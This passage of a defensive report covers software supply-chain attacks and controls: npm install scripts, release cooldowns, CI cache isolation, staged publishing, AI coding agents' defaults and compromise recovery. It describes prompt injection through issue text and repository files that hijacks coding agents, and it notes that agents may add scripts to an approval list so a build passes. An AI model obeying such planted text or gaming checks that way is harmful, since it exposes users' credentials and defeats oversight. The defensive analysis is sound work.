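Some package managers go further and ignore dangerous settings in project files. pnpm, an alternative to npm's command-line program, keeps registry logins in a setting that it reads only from the user's environment or global configuration. This prevents a tampered project file from sending a valid token to a different server, as The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists similar changes across several pnpm releases, which stop project files from affecting how pnpm updates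 itself or where it keeps its data.

This approach removes the need for a trust dialog for those settings. It would have prevented the Claude Code flaw in which a repository redirected requests that carried the user's API key. However, it works only for settings that a project has no good reason to control. Projects legitimately define their own tests and tools, so some executable configuration will always need review.

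### Install scripts off by default

Turning off install scripts prevents a package from running code through them when it is installed. npm's command-line program ran these scripts automatically for sixteen years. Version 12, released on 8 July 2026, skips them unless the project has approved them. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12 also blocks dependencies that come directly from Git repositories or web addresses, and no longer builds native code (code compiled for one type of machine) without permission.

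The 2026 worms had used most of these routes. Socket reports that some waves of Miasma, like testmetest, ran code through a build file without declaring an install script.

Skipping install scripts can break legitimate packages. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts* warns that a database driver or image tool may appear to install correctly and then fail, perhaps during a deployment. npm prints a warning when it skips a script but doesn't stop the installation. A stricter setting, off by default, turns the warning into an error.

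Paul McCarty, a vulnerability researcher, fears that many developers will approve every blocked script just to finish a build. He also wrote on his website, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, that harmless packages may adopt odd workarounds, which would make malicious ones harder to spot. Coding agents could make blind approval more common. They routinely edit the project's package.json file, which contains the list of approved scripts, and might add scripts to the list to get a build to pass. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve changes to the list.

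The protection has two other gaps. Robert notes in a blog post that npm blocks only the scripts of dependencies, so a project's own scripts still run. A developer who installs the dependencies of an unfamiliar repository may then run an attacker's code. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* points out that blocking scripts also doesn't affect code that runs when a program uses the package, which is how NVIDIA's malicious library worked.

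Nobody has yet reliably measured how many attacks the new default has stopped. ChainDrop in August and the Tensorlake compromise in October both used install scripts, even though npm 12 was already available. The attackers evidently expected to find enough machines with older versions or permissive settings. The default should still block install scripts for a team that has upgraded, whatever other projects do.

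### A delay before adopting new releases

A release delay, often called a cooldown, can stop a compromise from spreading from a registry to the projects that install from it. The package manager or update tool ignores a version until it has been public for a set time. If someone discovers malware in the meantime, the registry can remove the version before it reaches those projects.

Automatic updates make the delay more important. daily.dev's *Renovate & Dependabot* summarises research on the March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million weekly downloads. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, brought the malicious version to public repositories within five minutes. In total, 895 repositories upgraded to it, and 95 pull requests opened by automated tools were merged automatically, some without human involvement.

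Many of these attacks don't last long. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a delay before installing new releases could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious ones. In September 2025, infected versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages were available for around two hours. Datadog Security Labs judges that even a one-day delay would have stopped the malicious axios versions from spreading. The unauthorised Cline release was also short-lived, staying up for about eight hours.

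This is the best evidence for any control described here, because it compares the control with real attacks. But widely reported incidents mostly involve popular packages, which many people watch, while an obscure malicious package can remain available for years. A delay also gives little protection against invented package names, because an attacker can register one months before an agent installs it.

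GitHub warns that delays do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system. A delay can still help against a compromised build system if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages, which came from a compromised build, about half an hour after publication, so a one-day delay would have protected most users.

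#### How long to wait

Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says security updates are exempt, so teams don't have to wait for critical fixes. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* lists a one-day default for pnpm 11 and recent versions of Yarn, both alternatives to npm. npm has offered a delay since February 2026, but it is off by default. An agent that installs a package directly with npm can therefore get a version published minutes ago, even in a project where Dependabot waits three days.

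Nobody knows the best length for the delay. According to the abstract of a conference talk published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), no one had yet done an evidence-based analysis of how to tune it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted a delay before it became standard. Seven days was the most common choice, used in 64.3% of the configurations that set a general delay. The study did not test whether seven days worked better than three.

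A delay can also fail without anyone noticing. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one repository because a misnamed setting left it with no delay. Nesbitt describes how an old version of pnpm ignored the delay setting during an attack on Nx, a build tool. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error on an unrecognised setting, which should catch such mistakes.

Teams also have to keep their tools' settings consistent. If Dependabot proposes a version that is still too new for npm to install, the build fails, as Classmethod's *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* explains. A central control can prevent some of these mismatches. In October 2026 GitHub announced a firewall that checks npm packages against a company's policy before they reach a laptop, build machine or coding agent. Help Net Security's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026)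 reports that companies can set how long new versions are delayed. The firewall protects an agent only if the agent's installations go through it, so network rules should block direct access to the public registry.

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first. This is a fair criticism if it is victims who discover attacks. But scanners and researchers can examine a new release without using it in a real project, and they found several of the attacks in 2026. The delay gives them time to do this, and it would be much less useful if nobody did.

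### Separate caches

Separating caches stops an attacker from using a shared cache to move from a workflow that strangers can influence to one that publishes software. The attack on TanStack spread this way, and the attack on Cline probably did too.

In June 2026, GitHub stopped some workflows from adding to the default branch's cache, though they can still read it. The rule, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), applies when a workflow runs in the context of the default branch and someone outside the project can trigger the event that starts it. The announcement names the pull request trigger that the TanStack attacker used. It doesn't name newly opened issues, which triggered Cline's agent, but they appear to meet both conditions.

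Most projects lose little when a workflow can't save files to the cache. The workflow logs a warning and continues. To keep the speed benefit of caching, a team can fill the cache from a separate workflow that runs only after a maintainer accepts a change.

The rule removes a step that both attacks needed, though GitHub reports no measurements of its effect. Workflows that start after a merge or on a schedule can still write to the cache, so a malicious dependency that runs in one of them could plant files for the next. Separate cache keys for each workflow, which GitHub's security guidance recommends, reduce accidental sharing but don't stop an attacker whose code can write to the cache, because that code can choose any key. It is safer for the release workflow to use no cache, though each release would take a few minutes longer.

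GitHub also changed its standard tool for copying a repository into a workflow. Since 18 June, version 7 has blocked fetching code from a stranger's pull request in the most dangerous kinds of privileged workflow. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub planned to add this to older supported versions on 16 July. A workflow pinned to an exact earlier version won't receive the change until someone updates the pin. GitHub (2026) says the check doesn't cover workflows triggered by comments, or code that a workflow fetches by other means.

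### No publishing credentials near outsiders' text

The last control keeps a hijacked agent from publishing to the registry. A workflow that reads messages from strangers should have no publishing credentials and no way to pass files to a workflow that has them. Nightly and full releases also need separate credentials, or both will be only as secure as the weaker workflow.

npm's trusted publishing, which avoids permanent tokens, didn't protect TanStack, because the malware took a short-lived credential from inside the release job. Staged publishing adds a person. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) explains that a project can limit its workflow to uploading packages to a queue. A maintainer then approves each one with two-factor authentication, ideally from a trusted device. With this setting, malware in the release workflow could put a package in the queue but couldn't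 make it public.

Every release then has to wait for a maintainer, which may frustrate projects that publish several times a day. A maintainer who approves everything adds delay but little protection. Trusted publishing also works only with the large CI platforms, as Robert points out, so maintainers who build elsewhere have to keep using tokens.

Permanent tokens will soon be less useful to thieves. GitHub expects that from about January 2027, npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication, which ChainDrop relied on to spread, will be able to stage a package but not publish it directly. Until then, projects have to remove those tokens themselves.

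Trusted publishing has also had a flaw. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that npm identified an approved project by its name and workflow file, without checking the repository's permanent ID. If a project abandoned its name, someone else could claim it and publish new versions of packages that still trusted it. Researchers found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub now cancels publishing arrangements that it can't validate within 48 hours. Maintainers should delete these arrangements when a project moves or closes.

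### What teams get without changing anything

The table shows what the main tools do by default. The entries for agents come from the vendors' documentation and tests described in earlier sections.

| Tool | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skips dependencies' install scripts | New releases install immediately; the project's own scripts run |
| pnpm 11 | Skips install scripts and waits one day | Malicious code that runs when a program uses the package |
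| Dependabot | Waits three days for ordinary updates | Packages that an agent installs directly |
| GitHub Actions | Stops outsiders' workflows from writing to the main cache | Poisoned files from workflows that run after a merge |
| Codex in the cloud | No internet access while the agent works | Altered code in the pull request |
| Codex on a laptop | Keeps its own settings folder read-only | AGENTS.md, which is not on the list of protected paths |
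| Claude Code | A second model approves most actions in interactive terminal sessions | Hooks in a trusted folder, which run without the model |
| Cursor and Copilot command-line agents | Ask the user to trust a folder | A project's MCP servers, which started after one keypress in tests |

The package tools and GitHub Actions improved a good deal during 2026, but the agents' defaults still depend heavily on the user's judgement about whether to trust a folder, so most teams still have to set up isolation themselves.

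### A small pipeline before and after

The maintainers of the date library receive many bug reports, so they add an agent to sort them. They also publish a new version of the library every night.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting an issue | An agent with shell access reads the issue and edits its labels | A model without tools picks a label from a fixed list, and ordinary code applies it |
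| Cache | Both workflows can write to the same cache | The sorting workflow can't write, and the release workflow uses no cache |
| Agent files and workflows | Anyone who can commit may change them | A named maintainer has to approve changes |
| Dependencies | The newest versions, with their install scripts | Versions in the lockfile, at least three days old when chosen, with only approved scripts |
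| Release | A permanent token publishes immediately | A short-lived credential adds the package to a queue, and a maintainer approves it |

A stranger could attack the original pipeline the same way as Cline's, by opening an issue and using the cache to reach the publishing token, even if no maintainer makes a mistake that night.

In the new design, the same text may still fool the model, but the model can do no worse than choose the wrong label. An attacker who finds another way to run code in that workflow would have only read access to the cache and no publishing credential. Malware that reaches the release workflow another way, such as through a dependency, can only add a package to the queue.

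The first value stays at 0.9, because the text is just as persuasive and the language model is no better at recognising attacks. If the separate caches cut the second value from 0.5 to 0.05, and the approval step cuts the third from 0.2 to 0.02, the route succeeds in 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.09% of attempts, down from 9%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from about 99% to 4.4%.

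Unlike the old agent, the new one can't run code to reproduce a bug. If the maintainers want that feature back, they can run the code in a separate container with no secrets and no write access, and read the resulting report before acting on it.

A compromise can still spread in other ways. A maintainer may ask a coding agent on a laptop to fix the bug in the stranger's issue. That agent has much broader access and would read the planted text, so its session needs isolation too. A maintainer may also approve a bad release, particularly if the infected package arrives on a night when everyone expects a release. Comparing the package with an independent build from the same source would let the maintainer check more than its name and version number.

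### Recovering from a compromise

Uninstalling a malicious package stops one copy of the code, but by then the malware may have stolen credentials, planted hooks, changed repositories or published infected versions of other packages. GitHub notes that recent malware steals credentials both to spread immediately and for later use. An attacker may therefore still publish an unauthorised release weeks after the developer has fully cleaned the laptop.

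The order of the next steps matters because revoking a stolen token can cause some malware to delete files. After the TanStack attack, a developer who revoked a stolen GitHub token first could lose their home folder, along with evidence of what the malware had done.

A safer order is:

1. Disconnect the infected machine and shut it down, so that no malicious program is still running.
2. From a different, clean machine, revoke and replace every credential the infected one could reach.
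3. Check that each old credential no longer works.
4. Inspect repositories, accounts and published packages for changes.
5. Rebuild the machine, and any software built on it, from sources that predate the compromise.

The first two steps should take minutes. Waiting for the TanStack malware's 24-hour limit to pass would let the thief use the tokens for another day. If nobody can reach the infected machine quickly, it is usually better to revoke the tokens anyway and risk losing the files, since a backup can restore a home folder but can't undo a malicious release. A temporary CI machine that has already shut down has no files to protect, so the team can revoke its credentials immediately.

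The third step is easy to skip. When Cline deleted the wrong npm token, it could have caught the mistake by trying the token it meant to delete from a clean machine.

The inspection has to cover more than the infected project:

- On the machine, look for hooks, MCP servers and editor tasks that nobody remembers adding, changed Git templates, background programs and unfamiliar login keys.
- In every repository the stolen credentials could reach, check all branches for changes to agent settings, instruction files and CI workflows. Clear the build caches as well.
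- On the registry, compare recent releases with their source code and review who can publish, including any trusted publishing arrangements.
- In the project's own code, review what agents wrote while the malicious package or instruction file was present.

A search on GitHub's website isn't enough for the second item, because the testmetest worm's files were too large for GitHub to index. Searching a full local copy would find them, as long as nobody opens that copy in an editor or agent that already trusts the folder.

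The last item takes the most time and is the one teams are most likely to leave out. A record of which packages and instruction files each session used would narrow the search. Without one, the team may have to review everything its agents wrote while the malicious file was present.
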